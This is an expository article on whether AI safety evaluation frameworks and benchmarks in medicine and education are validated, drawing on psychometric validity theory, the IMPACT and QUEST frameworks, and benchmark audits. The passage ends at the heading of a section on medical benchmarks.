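# Unvalidated AI safety evaluation frameworks in medicine, law and education

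## What an evaluation framework is and what it means to validate one

An AI safety evaluation framework is a procedure for judging whether an artificial intelligence system is safe enough to use. It may be a set of exam questions, a scoring sheet, a checklist, or instructions for people who try to make a system fail. Since 2023, researchers, software vendors and professional bodies have proposed a large number of frameworks for medicine, law and education, many aimed at large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Few come with evidence that a system that does well on the framework will behave safely with real patients, clients or students. Testing specialists call the process of gathering this evidence validation, and a framework without such evidence is unvalidated.

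The gap matters most to whoever has to act on a result. Suppose a vendor offers a hospital a chatbot that answers patients' questions between appointments, such as whether a new rash needs attention, what to do about a missed dose of a blood thinner, or when chest pain calls for an ambulance. According to the brochure, the chatbot passed a published safety framework with a score of 92%. The purchasing committee has to decide how far to rely on that pass. It could mean that the chatbot picked the right option on 92% of a set of multiple-choice questions, that two doctors read fifty of its answers and gave them high marks, or that somebody at the vendor filled in a form, since people use the word "framework" for all of these.

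### Kinds of framework

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare AI systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, treats each one as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. Its example is GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. A benchmark's output is a number, usually the percentage of items answered correctly. Anyone can rerun the benchmark cheaply on the next model, which explains much of its appeal.

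Many medical and legal questions have no single right answer. For these, developers write a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often weighted, that a grader uses to score an open-ended answer. A rubric for a question about chest pain might give five points for advice to call an ambulance and two for asking how long the pain has lasted, and subtract points for recommending an antacid. The grader may be a doctor or an LLM judge, meaning a language model that grades another model's answers. The output is again a number, but it depends on the grader as well as the chatbot.

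Reporting guidelines are checklists of what a study must disclose, such as which version of the model the researchers tested, what instructions they gave it, and who marked the answers. They make reports more complete and useful to readers, but they do not measure safety, because a study can satisfy every item while reporting that the chatbot is dangerous.

A governance checklist is a list of questions for the organisation that will run the chatbot: who is responsible for its mistakes, how staff report a bad reply, whether someone has reviewed the privacy terms. The result is a completed form, a list of gaps, or a decision to proceed, and nobody has to look at what the chatbot writes to produce it.

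Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail, and a red-teaming protocol specifies who searches, for how long and for what. It produces a list of failures, sometimes with a failure rate. That rate depends as much on the search as on the system, since a team may find no failures either because the chatbot is robust or because the team stopped too early.

### How psychologists came to ask the question

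Psychologists faced the hospital's problem long before chatbots existed. They can't measure depression or intelligence as directly as temperature, so they ask questions and infer the hidden trait, which they call a construct, from the answers. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) applies this scheme to AI. The language model is the test-taker, its capability is the construct, the benchmark is the questionnaire, and accuracy on the benchmark is the test score. Whatever researchers then claim about the model is an inference from that score, and they need to support that inference.

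The classic account is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Both had served on an American Psychological Association committee that worked from 1950 to 1954 to specify what developers should investigate before publishing a test. The committee distinguished four types of validity: predictive, concurrent, content and construct. Predictive and concurrent validity are both judged by comparing the test with an outside measure, or criterion, so many later writers, including Alaa and colleagues, merge them and count three types.

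Construct validity was the new idea, and the 1955 paper illustrates its purpose with an invented example. Suppose that scores on some test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. If the tester claims only that X predicts sweating, the correlation is enough evidence. If the tester claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, more evidence is needed, because X might measure academic ambition instead. Cronbach and Meehl imagine that X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. These results would make the ambition theory look weak and the anxiety theory fairly strong.

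Safety, like anxiety, can't be measured directly. If a vendor says a chatbot answered 92% of certain questions correctly, an answer sheet is enough to check the claim, but calling the chatbot safe on the basis of that score is a much larger claim.

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the company behind the TOEFL and GRE exams, later argued that the separate types of validity were parts of a single question. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he argued that evidence about a test's content and evidence about its correlation with outcomes both bear on what the score means, so both belong under construct validity. This view is summarized in the slogan "all validity is construct validity." Messick also applied the principle to qualitative judgments and to measurements of objects and institutions, which makes it easier to apply to software.

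Messick also named two ways a score can go wrong. The test can leave out part of the construct, as a medical benchmark does if it covers diagnoses but not drug doses. The score can also reflect something outside the construct. A model trained on the test questions will score higher than its medical skill warrants, and a model that gives correct medical answers in the wrong format will score lower.

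### Validating an interpretation

The question "Is this test valid?" is therefore incomplete. Cronbach and Meehl had already written that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Michael Kane, also of ETS, set out a method based on this point in the *Journal of Educational Measurement* in 2013. The tester first writes down every inference and assumption that leads from the answers to the proposed conclusion and its use, then checks whether each is plausible. More ambitious claims need more support. NCME's *Testing Standards* page describes the US professional standards for testing as a joint publication of three educational and psychological bodies. Those standards also attach validity to interpretations of scores for proposed uses.

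*Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016), a primer for people who test doctors and nurses, divides Kane's argument into four inferences. The hospital can apply them to its brochure.

1. Scoring. Does the 92% faithfully record what the chatbot wrote, or did the marking scheme reject good answers and accept bad ones?
2. Generalisation. Would the chatbot score about the same on a different set of questions of the same sort?
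3. Extrapolation. Does performance on tidy written questions carry over to a frightened patient who types at midnight and leaves out the one symptom that matters?
4. Decision. Even if it does carry over, is that a good enough reason to let the chatbot reply without a nurse, given what may happen in the other 8% of cases?

The brochure's figure alone is not evidence for any of the last three. Extrapolation requires an especially large inference when the framework uses an exam designed for humans. Alaa and colleagues point out that licensing exams work as proxies for a doctor's readiness because examiners have refined them over decades of observing people, but they see no compelling reason to assume that the exams serve the same purpose for language models.

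The decision step can fail even when every earlier step holds. Cook and Hatala's example is the blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA). Its results are highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer, yet doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because it leads to biopsies in healthy men and finds cancers whose treatment often does not help. It remains useful for monitoring patients after prostate cancer treatment.

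Cizek (2016), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns, the support for what a score means and the support for what people do with it. He may well be right about the terminology. Kane includes both under validity, but agrees that validating an interpretation does not validate a use that rests on it. A hospital needs support for both what a score means and how it uses the score, whichever definition of validity it adopts.

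### The kinds of validity, on one questionnaire

Alaa and colleagues explain the classical terms using the Beck Depression Inventory, a multiple-choice questionnaire that the psychiatrist Aaron Beck and colleagues published in 1961 to measure how severe depression is. It is a good example because psychologists have spent decades checking it.

Reliability is the degree to which repeated scoring, or scoring by different graders, gives the same result. A patient whose mood has not changed should get about the same score on a depression questionnaire this week as last week. Reliability is necessary, because a score that varies at random measures nothing, but it is not enough to show that the questionnaire measures depression. Patients' answers about their shoe size, for example, would be extremely reliable but unrelated to depression.

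A test has face validity if it appears to measure what it is meant to measure, as questions about sadness appear to measure depression. Cook and Hatala advise against using the term, and compare judging a test this way to guessing a car's speed from its colour.

Content validity is the degree to which the items cover the subject, and experts usually judge it. A 1982 study cited by Alaa and colleagues compared the Beck inventory with the official diagnostic criteria for depression and found that it captured six of the nine criteria then in force. The inventory only partly covered changes in sleep and eating, and it did not cover agitation. A similar list of gaps would be useful for a medical benchmark.

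Criterion validity is the degree to which scores match an outside outcome. In the concurrent form, researchers measure both at about the same time, such as a questionnaire score and a psychiatrist's diagnosis. In the predictive form, the outcome comes later. Green, Brown and colleagues (2015), in *The Predictive Validity of the Beck Depression Inventory Suicide Item*, tested the inventory's single question about suicide by following 5,200 psychiatric outpatients for up to 20 years. The risk of death by suicide rose with each higher rating on the item. They recommend the item only as a quick screen, with a full assessment by a clinician after a positive answer. Their evidence supports using that question as a screen, but the rest of the inventory needs its own evidence.

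The criterion used to check a test can itself be poor. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid partly because the man straightened a crooked desk blotter, and they doubt that such a rating deserves more trust than the test. The same doubt applies when developers check an AI framework against a few doctors' opinions of a chatbot's answers.

Convergent validity means that scores agree with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity means that they do not track measures of something unrelated. The Beck inventory has good convergent validity, since its scores rise and fall with those of other depression scales. Its discriminant validity is weaker, since scores also rise with anxiety, partly because the two conditions often occur together. A high score can therefore mislead a clinician who takes it as proof of depression. A rubric for safe medical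 advice would have a similar problem if its scores mostly followed the length of the answers.

### Four achievements under one word

When the developers of a framework call it "validated", they may have done any of the following.

| What the developers showed | Technical name | What the hospital still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agreed that the items are relevant and cover the subject | Content validity | Whether a chatbot that handles the items well also handles patients well |
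| Graders agreed with one another on the scores | Reliability | Whether the score they agreed on is the right one |
| Scores matched those on another test | Convergent validity | Whether the other test predicts anything |
| Scores predicted what happened in use | Predictive validity | Whether the prediction holds for its own patients and its own use |

Cook and Hatala observe that calling an assessment "validated" means only that somebody collected evidence, which may have been unfavourable.

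Only prediction directly supports a claim about safety in use, because the other three don't involve observing use. They can all go well while the chatbot does harm. A panel of experts can approve questions worded in ways no real patient would use, and two graders who share a blind spot can agree perfectly and both be wrong. Agreement with an older test is only as good as the evidence for that test, and if the older test is also unvalidated, the two may simply share a flaw. Even prediction supports a safety claim only if the predicted outcome is relevant. Evidence that a framework predicts patients' satisfaction with a chatbot doesn't show that it predicts how many of them the chatbot harms.

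A fair objection to relying so heavily on prediction is that, according to Messick, validity does not require any one form of evidence. He held that other evidence can count for more when a study against outcomes is impossible because the samples are too small or the outcome measure is contaminated. Some of the harms that worry hospitals most are rare, and a study large enough to count them may never happen. The best available evidence is then content evidence and a close look at how the chatbot reaches its answers. The claim should be limited to what that evidence can support, such as "covers the emergencies that our experts listed" rather than "safe for patients".

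Cronbach and Meehl were stricter. They wrote that the burden of proof is on the test when someone wants to use it in practice, and that until the evidence is in, a user has no justification for basing final decisions on it. At best, the test can suggest things to check by other means. By that standard, the hospital could use an unvalidated framework to list concerns about the chatbot, but not to approve the purchase.

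### The tool and the framework

Validating the chatbot is different from validating the framework, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the hospital runs 500 of its own patients' questions through the chatbot and has nurses check every reply. This is local validation, which means testing a tool on the buyer's own patients, records or cases before or during use. It produces good evidence about the chatbot but almost none about the framework, because one chatbot's score and local error rate cannot show whether higher scores go with fewer errors.

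To evaluate a framework, someone has to score several AI systems on it, observe how each performs in use, and check whether the systems with better scores did less harm. This is called a meta-evaluation because it evaluates a framework rather than an AI system. Alaa and colleagues attempted a small one, comparing models' results on a benchmark of medical exam questions with their results on real hospital records.

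Whether the chatbot works and whether the framework is valid are separate questions. The chatbot may work well at the hospital even though the framework that passed it is worthless, and a framework with a strong predictive record will still pass some bad chatbots, just as a good screening test misses some cancers. When the vendor replaces the model behind its chatbot, the hospital's 500 checked replies no longer show how the chatbot performs, and the nurses have to start again. The evidence for the framework can still apply if the new model is similar enough to the old ones for the framework's predictive record to hold.

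## How many frameworks have been proposed, and how they are made

Nobody seems to have made a yearly count of AI evaluation frameworks in medicine, law and education. Reviewers in medicine have counted AI evaluation studies, which are easier to find. Their figures show how quickly this work has grown and what evaluators tend to look at, but not how many separate frameworks exist.

### What the reviews counted

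Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, searched five databases on 15 January 2025 and extracted data from 761 articles. Seven were published in 2022, 160 in 2023 and 557 in 2024. The team then narrowed the set to 247 studies with results it could score. Of these, 143 addressed accuracy, 23 addressed control of harmful information, two addressed privacy and none addressed security.

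The count of 93 studies on fairness is probably too high. The team sorted studies by keyword, with help from a language model, and its keywords for fairness included "concise" and "comprehensive", so a study that rated answers for brevity could count as a study of fairness. The zero for security means that no study reported a score for it, though some may have discussed it without measuring it.

*The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed a narrower group of studies, those published up to July 2025 in which people judged a model's answers. It found 71, with six from 2023, 32 from 2024 and 33 from the first seven months of 2025. Only 12 of the 71 checked whether an answer could harm someone. Researchers used their own rubric in 23 studies, relied on a validated instrument alone in two, and combined several methods in another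 14.

Even a validated instrument may not have been validated for chatbots. Yang and colleagues give the examples of DISCERN and the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool, both designed for judging health information written for patients. Evidence that a tool works on a leaflet does not automatically apply to a chatbot, which may answer the same question differently at different times.

Earlier reviewers had found similar gaps. Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026), in *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, cite a review of 519 studies of language models in healthcare, only 5% of which used real patient data. The models in the older studies are out of date, but the finding still matters because it concerns the data researchers chose to test on.

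The closest thing to a count of frameworks covers all of digital health. *Suitable Evaluation Frameworks for Disease-Agnostic Platforms for Remote Patient Monitoring* lists 254 frameworks dated from 1994 to 2024, more than half of them from 2016 or later, so people were already proposing new frameworks before ChatGPT. Fewer than a third of the 254 applied across all domains of digital health evaluation.

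The number of AI frameworks depends on what counts as one. If every home-made rubric counts, there are probably hundreds. A stricter definition would exclude some well-known ones. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* (2026) says that CONSORT-AI, SPIRIT-AI, GAMER, STAGER and METRICS mainly aim to standardise how researchers describe their studies. It contrasts them with AIMS, a framework for nursing education that covers both the instructions given to a chatbot simulating a patient and the chatbot's performance in that role.

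The share of frameworks that anyone tested after publication is even harder to find. Yang and colleagues and Matsuoka and colleagues counted evaluations of AI systems, so their numbers don't give this share. In *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI*, López Medina, Oliveros-Navarro and colleagues (2026) set out to map the frameworks themselves, and report inconsistent validation requirements and guidelines of varying rigour. For now, the claim that few frameworks have a record of predicting safety rests on reading the framework papers one by one and on audits of benchmarks, which reviewers have sampled more systematically than frameworks.

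### Reviews that end in a new framework

Many of these papers review the literature, find no agreed standard, and propose one. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 studies and found gaps in the reliability, generalisability and applicability of the methods people used to judge models' answers. It then proposed QUEST, which guides evaluators through planning, scoring and review. QUEST is named after the initials of its five principles, which are quality of information, the model's understanding and reasoning, expression style, safety of the answers, and users' trust in them.

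Other researchers have used QUEST, which is not true of most rubrics. In *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility* (2026), a study of advice on bone stress injuries, five experts rated answers on seven dimensions drawn from the QUEST principles. *Accuracy and Knowledge Base Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o, Gemini-2.0-Flash, and DeepSeek-V3* (2026), a study of weight-loss surgery, also cites QUEST and describes its design as closely aligned with such frameworks, but it scored little besides accuracy. It did not evaluate expression, considered safety only indirectly through correctness, and inferred trust from the experts' scores.

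Reuse like this makes a framework better known without making it better supported, because the ratings test the chatbots and not QUEST.

*Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026) shows the pattern in more recent literature. Ferreira and Rosa searched for work published from January 2019 to April 2026 and included 78 studies. Of these, 52 used benchmarks or old records, 17 simulated a clinical workflow, and nine involved real clinical use. Only 18 reported any analysis of bias, a much lower share than the keyword count by Matsuoka and colleagues suggests. They then proposed a framework with five dimensions (technical performance, clinical validity, equity, workflow integration and governance) and three tiers of risk.

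To justify the addition, Ferreira and Rosa compared their dimensions with six existing frameworks and reporting guidelines, including QUEST. By their reading, none of the six covers equity audits or the effect on clinicians' workflow. This is a reasonable way to look for gaps in the topics frameworks mention, but it doesn't test whether any of the seven, including the new one, identifies unsafe systems. Ferreira and Rosa describe the requirements for their two higher tiers as minimum standards "pending prospective validation", and say the framework would benefit from work with clinicians, patients and policymakers.

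Confusion over the name QUEST is a small sign of how crowded the field has become. The comparison's notes expand it as "quality evaluation of scientific trustworthiness", which does not match the five principles. An unrelated QUEST from 2018 is a short tool for rating online health information. A framework for intensive care draws on the 2018 tool, so a hospital that reads "based on QUEST" in a brochure cannot tell from the name alone which one is meant.

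For *An Evaluation Framework for Large Language Models in Clinical Nursing*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) extracted 37 measures from 42 studies. Eight experts from three healthcare institutions and a university met three times between August and October 2025 and sorted the measures into six domains. The project also produced a classification of nursing scenarios and a checklist for technical reporting. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* reviews existing frameworks, guidelines and checklists for putting AI into healthcare and presents a maturity model, a staged scale of how well prepared an organisation is.

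A framework that starts from the literature can reproduce its gaps. If earlier researchers mostly measured accuracy, a list compiled from their papers will have many items on accuracy and few on whatever they ignored. Ma and colleagues thought that knowledge specific to nursing practice might deserve its own dimension, but the 42 studies had covered it too inconsistently for them to define one. The eight experts could add missing items in the first meeting, which helps, but only those that occurred to them.

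### From a literature search to an index

Developers usually start by searching for earlier studies and instruments. They list every criterion they find, merge duplicates, and group the resulting criteria under headings, often called domains. They then recruit a panel by purposive sampling, which means choosing people for their expertise and background rather than at random.

The panel judges each item's relevance or necessity. In the Delphi method, a common format, members rate the items privately, see a summary of the group's ratings, and rate again until opinions settle. Other teams hold one vote or only discuss the items. Ma and colleagues used discussion alone and stopped when no substantive disagreement remained, so their framework has no index of agreement. Developers who collect ratings or votes calculate an index for each item, drop the items below a threshold, and publish the rest.

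The most common index is the item-level content validity index, or I-CVI. Suppose a panel of ten considers this item for the hospital's chatbot: "Advises calling an ambulance when the symptoms suggest a heart attack." Each expert rates it from 1 (not relevant) to 4 (highly relevant). Ratings of 3 and 4 count as "relevant", and the index is the share of experts who gave one. If nine of the ten did so,

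I-CVI = 9 / 10 = 0.90

which is comfortably above 0.78, the commonly accepted threshold.

The index of 0.90 is useful to know, because it would be worrying if cardiologists thought the item irrelevant. But nobody has yet tested a chatbot on the item. Every chatbot may pass it, in which case it cannot help a hospital choose between them. Graders may disagree about which symptoms "suggest" a heart attack. A chatbot may also pass on neatly written questions but fail when a patient describes the pain as indigestion. The index would be 0.90 in all of these cases, because it is calculated entirely from opinions about the item's wording.

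The index is also coarse. With ten experts, one change of mind moves it by 0.10, and nine "quite relevant" ratings give the same score as nine "highly relevant" ones. Developers often report the mean index of only the items they kept. Removing the weakest items always makes this mean higher than the mean for the full list the panel rated.

### IMPACT, a worked example

The intensive care framework mentioned above is IMPACT, which stands for Integration, Mastery, Precision, Applicability, Comprehensiveness and Timeliness. In *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care*, Yeh, Shih and colleagues (2026) describe the framework's development in enough detail for readers to follow each decision. The paper's full title includes the phrase "development and multinational consensus validation".

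A group at National Taiwan University Hospital began work on the framework in November 2024. The group reviewed five existing instruments, including DISCERN and the older QUEST, and drafted domains and subitems from them. A Taiwanese critical care society adopted the project in January 2025, and participants at a symposium that October helped refine the wording. In November 2025, 58 panellists from 12 countries and regions reviewed the draft. Thirty-six were from Taiwan, four from the United States, three from Australia, and one or two from each of the other places. Most were intensive care doctors. No patients or members of the public took part.

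In December 2025, 42 of the panellists voted, in a single round. Besides the I-CVI, the team used the content validity ratio (CVR), which measures whether experts think an item necessary:

CVR = (Nₑ − N/2) / (N/2)

Here N is the number of voters and Nₑ is the number who call the item necessary. The ratio is 0 if half do and 1 if all do. The team required at least 70% agreement, which meant 30 of the 42 votes, or a CVR of (30 − 21) / 21 = 0.43. It also required an I-CVI of at least 0.80, slightly stricter than the usual threshold, and counted any missing rating as a vote against the item.

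All six domains passed, with an average I-CVI of 0.92. Of the 24 candidate subitems, 21 were kept. "Accuracy of content" received every vote, while "next-step planning" received 29 (69.0%), one too few to pass. The steering committee removed it along with "alternative options" and "mechanistic understanding", noting that all three overlapped with other subitems. Average agreement was 85.7% for the 21 subitems kept and 83.3% for all 24, so removing the three raised the average only slightly.

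A more serious concern is that the eight members of the steering committee voted on wording they had already approved. Yeh and colleagues tested whether this mattered by recalculating the results without the committee's votes. All the domains still passed, but two of the 21 subitems dropped to 0.79, just under the team's own threshold and still above the usual 0.78. The committee's votes therefore made little difference, and the team deserves credit for letting readers check this.

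The experts' vote does not show that the six domains are distinct. Yeh and colleagues argue that the results support the distinction because each domain passed its threshold separately, but a panel can call two domains necessary even when they are nearly the same. To test whether Integration and Applicability differ, someone would have to score many AI answers on both and check whether the scores ever diverge. This would be a test of discriminant validity.

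The team has applied IMPACT to an AI system. In *Enhancing large language model clinical support information* (2026), researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted risks of death for intensive care patients and had it write clinical reports under three sets of instructions. Yeh and colleagues say this study used IMPACT to evaluate the reports and confirms that the framework is feasible. The researchers worked from de-identified records of real patients admitted between 2008 and 2022. No doctor treated anyone on the basis of the reports, so the study could not test whether reports with high IMPACT scores lead to better care than those with low scores.

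Yeh and colleagues state that they did not link IMPACT scores to clinical outcomes, and they call studying that link an important next step. They have good evidence of content validity and early results on grader agreement. But their abstract calls IMPACT a "validated framework", and a purchasing committee could easily take that to mean that the framework catches dangerous advice.

### Whether more frameworks are a problem

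Bielick and colleagues argue that the growing number of competing frameworks is a symptom of a "foundational crisis", in which researchers lack shared principles for what counts as a rigorous evaluation, rather than a sign of a maturing field. On this view, another list of criteria will not help, because the lists result from an unresolved disagreement about those principles.

They then propose five principles, abbreviated LTARC:

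- **Local.** Evaluators should test a system in the setting and population where people will use it.
- **Task-specific.** They should test the job the system will do, and check that the outcome they measure stands for the one they care about. Use of healthcare, for instance, is a poor stand-in for severity of illness, because people with little access to care use less of it however ill they are.
- **Agile.** They should keep testing after deployment, since patients, treatments and models all change.
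- **Reflective.** They should record their own assumptions, backgrounds and funding, because every choice of measure favours somebody's idea of success.
- **Community-partnered.** Patients and other affected people should share decisions about what to measure and whether to deploy, for example through an advisory board that can veto model updates.

Bielick and colleagues anticipate the objection that LTARC is one more framework. They say that its principles complement existing frameworks and should guide how people apply them, and that reporting standards and risk management schemes remain essential. They also write that the emphasis should not be on adding frameworks "to an already crowded landscape", although they call LTARC a framework several times in the same paper. Leo Anthony Celi, a researcher at MIT, co-wrote both this paper and the IMPACT paper, which came out two weeks apart.

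The defence has merit. LTARC has no items to score, so a vendor cannot advertise 92% on it, and it covers matters that a list of criteria for good answers leaves out, such as where the testing happens and who has a say. A hospital could use IMPACT's subitems and still follow all five principles by scoring reports on its own patients, repeating the scoring after each update and asking patients' families what the list is missing.

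However, the evidence for LTARC is no stronger than the evidence for the frameworks it is meant to guide. Bielick and colleagues illustrate the principles with an AI system for reading scans in two imagined hospitals, one a wealthy academic centre and the other serving mostly uninsured patients. They don't compare hospitals that follow the principles with those that do not, and they concede that LTARC describes "an aspiration rather than a reality".

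Their diagnosis also seems only half right. Framework developers agree on what makes a good answer more than the number of frameworks suggests, but they define their criteria differently. Yang and colleagues could fit most of the criteria in 71 studies under six headings: accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency. QUEST, IMPACT and the nursing framework include many of the same criteria. But Yang and colleagues also found that "usefulness" meant relevance in some studies, completeness in others and clarity in still others, and that five studies did not define their criteria. To fix this, researchers would need common definitions as well as shared principles, and then some way to test which definitions identify the systems that do harm.

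### Why there are so many

The best-supported explanation for the number of frameworks is that evaluation studies multiplied and each team needed a way to mark the answers. Matsuoka and colleagues counted 160 such articles in 2023 and 557 in 2024. A surgeon who wants to know how well a chatbot answers questions about hip replacements can write a five-point scale in an afternoon. The 23 studies with home-made rubrics in the review by Yang and colleagues fit this explanation, though one can't tell from that figure how many of those teams looked for an existing rubric first.

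Low cost probably matters too, judging by the methods. Ferreira and Rosa produced their framework by themselves. Ma and colleagues needed eight experts and three meetings. The IMPACT panellists were unpaid, yet Yeh and colleagues cite limited resources as a reason for holding only one round of voting. None of these teams published a budget, but a study of outcomes would clearly be a larger project, because it would require several AI systems in use on real wards and staff to record what went wrong.

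Sceptics' first explanation is publication incentives. A new framework gives its authors a name and an acronym for others to cite, while a test of somebody else's framework may produce a null result. Bielick and colleagues list academic metrics that reward publication volume among the barriers to better evaluation. This is plausible, but they offer no data on it, and nobody has shown that journals prefer new frameworks to tests of old ones.

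The evidence for demand from regulators is mixed. Matsuoka and colleagues point to the European Union's AI Act, the US Food and Drug Administration's approach to medical software and guidance from the World Health Organization. Ferreira and Rosa go further and match each of their risk tiers to particular rules and technical standards, partly to help hospital procurement teams. These examples show that developers have regulation in mind, but not whether any regulator asked for these frameworks or gives weight to a good result on one.

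That leaves differences between specialties, where the review by Yang and colleagues offers some numbers. They divided their 71 studies into clinical uses, such as helping a doctor choose a treatment, and public health uses, such as answering patients' questions. The two groups emphasised different things:

| What the evaluators checked | Clinical studies (26) | Public health studies (45) |
|---|---|---|
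| Agreement with medical guidelines | 7 (27%) | 5 (11%) |
| Logical structure of the answer | 4 (15%) | 1 (2%) |
| Whether the reader could understand it | 7 (27%) | 20 (44%) |
| Potential for harm | 2 (8%) | 10 (22%) |

Yang and colleagues conclude that no universal standard will do. The table partly supports this. A doctor can cope with jargon that would mislead a patient, so it makes sense to check readability more often in answers to patients. But the table only counts what evaluators did, and some of their choices are difficult to defend. It is hard to see why potential harm should matter less in treatment advice than in answers to the public, so the low figure for harm in the clinical column looks more like an omission than a specialist need.

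Still, the general argument for specialised frameworks is sound. IMPACT's Timeliness domain covers whether an AI system recognises urgency, puts actions in the right order and adjusts the interval before the next check as the patient's condition changes. These abilities can determine whether a patient in intensive care survives, but they would matter little in an acne clinic. A panel of intensive care doctors is more likely to think of them than a panel of generalists. Much of the rest of IMPACT, including accuracy, current knowledge and openness about uncertainty, would apply on any ward. A shared core with additions for each specialty would meet the same need with far fewer frameworks. Yeh and colleagues plan something similar within intensive care, with extensions called IMPACT-Sepsis and IMPACT-ARDS (acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure).

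Developers can also fairly reply that consensus has to come first. Yeh and colleagues point out that critical care has no gold standard for judging AI output, and that researchers need a reliable way to identify harmful advice before they can study its effects. They are right that a score has to exist before anyone can correlate it with outcomes, and expert opinion is a sensible source for a first draft. Ma and colleagues handle this stage well by calling their framework and checklist preliminary tools that others should validate prospectively before anyone adopts them as formal guidelines.

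The reply is weaker when a team presents the first step as the complete work, or when each new team repeats that step. Specialists who want a framework for their own field could start with the items in QUEST or IMPACT, add the few their patients need, and use the time saved to check scores against errors in practice. For IMPACT, Yeh and colleagues have already written five scoring indicators for each subitem, 105 in all, and plan sample cases of sepsis, lung failure and kidney injury to help graders apply them consistently, but the prospective studies of patient outcomes are still to come.

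## Audits of the benchmarks themselves

Auditing a benchmark takes much less work than checking its scores against harm in use. Auditors write a checklist of good practice, collect published benchmarks, read their papers and code, and rate each benchmark on each item. Most meta-evaluations so far take this form, and they provide the best available figures on how developers build benchmarks.

### BetterBench, the early model

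*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scores 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria drawn from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. The criteria cover every stage from design to maintenance, and a benchmark earns 0, 5, 10 or 15 points on each. At least two members of the team scored each benchmark separately and then agreed on a final score.

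MMLU, a widely quoted multiple-choice test of general knowledge, scored lowest, with an average of 5.5. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, scored 11.0. The companies that launched GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini had reported results on both without mentioning any difference in quality. For 14 of the 24 benchmarks, the developers had neither run the same model more than once nor reported any statistical uncertainty, so readers could not tell whether one model's lead over another was real or due to chance.

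Reuel and colleagues left construct validity out of their scoring because they thought judging it would take in-depth analysis by experts in each field. A benchmark could therefore score well on their checklist without measuring what its name suggests.

### What 29 reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined construct validity directly. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, none later than 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model (GPT-4o mini) narrowed them to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445. For each paper, the reviewers then answered a fixed list of questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, what tasks it used, how it scored them, and what its developers claimed.

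Most papers (78.2%) defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure. The review describes 47.8% of those definitions as contested, meaning that people use the term in many ways or have no clear definition of it, as with "harmlessness". The true share may be higher, because the appendix counts 225 contested definitions and 203 widely agreed ones. The percentages for contested and agreed definitions may have been swapped in the main text.

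Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. On a small benchmark of 200 questions, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about four points, so a chatbot's two-point lead may be due to chance.

Just over half the papers (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity, but the reviewers used a generous standard, under which a paper could qualify if its developers argued that their design captured what users want. The reviewers also report that 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting, but according to the appendix, only 23 of the 445 papers (about 5%) did so. The rest of that figure seems to come from 119 benchmarks that the reviewers already considered realistic. The 23 papers come closest to testing whether a score carries over to practice.

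Bean and colleagues end with eight recommendations for developers:

1. Define what the benchmark measures and what it leaves out.
2. Measure only that, and not, for example, how well a model follows a required format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task.
4. When reusing older data, explain its limitations and compare results on the old and new versions.
5. Prepare for contamination.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
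7. Analyse the errors, to see whether models fail at the skill in question or at something else.
8. Justify each step from the definition to the final claim.

When students sit a mathematics exam without calculators, the examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on such an exam is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles large numbers.

The conference sample excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review and benchmarks published in specialist journals, probably including many in medicine, law and education. The percentages therefore describe practices in mainstream AI research, and a medical benchmark could be better or worse than average.

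### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test items or close copies of them. Developers train language models on web text, and many benchmarks are online with their answers. A model trained on a question can reproduce the answer without working it out.

Bean and colleagues consider contamination likely even when model developers act in good faith. They also describe a subtler form, in which developers keep the techniques that raise scores on a popular benchmark, and over time their methods fit that benchmark better than the underlying skill.

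One way to detect contamination is to search the training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test. Outsiders can rarely do this for commercial models, because they can't see the training data. Another way is to write new questions of the same kind and compare the scores. When researchers did this for GSM8K, the mathematics benchmark, performance dropped significantly, and Bean and colleagues conclude that contamination had probably occurred.

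Keeping benchmark questions out of training data is easier than detecting them there later. Benchmark developers can keep some questions private, or add a canary string, a unique code that lets companies find the benchmark's files and remove them before training. But as Reuel and colleagues point out, benchmark developers cannot make companies remove the files.

### MedCheck and the medical benchmarks

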